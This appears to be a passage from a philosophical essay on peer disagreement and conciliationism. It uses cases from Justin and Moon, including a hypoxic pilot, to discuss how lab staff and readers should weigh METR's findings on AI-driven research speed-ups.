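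In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends a narrower rule that allows this, because it excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If the researcher and the academic are peers at reading public data, their disagreement gives each reason to doubt their own reading. The researcher can't dismiss the academic by insisting on his own interpretation of a public graph, but he can cite a training result the academic has never seen. Justin admits it isn't always clear which evidence belongs to the shared background. A lab's result could be hard to classify once rumours about it have spread.

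*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (Moon, 2016) offers further counterexamples. In one that Justin retells, Rory learns from a reliable source that David is at a party and that Peter is unreliable about where David is. She can ignore Peter when he says that David stayed at home, even though her reason for distrusting him comes from the same source as her belief about David. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic are in a similar position. They can base a forecast on METR's estimate of the speed-up and use METR's doubts about the staff's informal polls to discount an employee who cites those polls.

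Justin also discusses a pilot, Rory, who calculates mid-flight that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot, Max, warns her that at this altitude they may be short of oxygen, which can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot noticing. Pilots in that state get such calculations right only half the time. Rory can't dismiss the warning because she feels sure of her sums, since she would feel just as sure if she were short of oxygen. Lab staff face a milder version of this problem. METR has found that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, so a researcher who feels ten times faster can't use that feeling to show that she is an exception.
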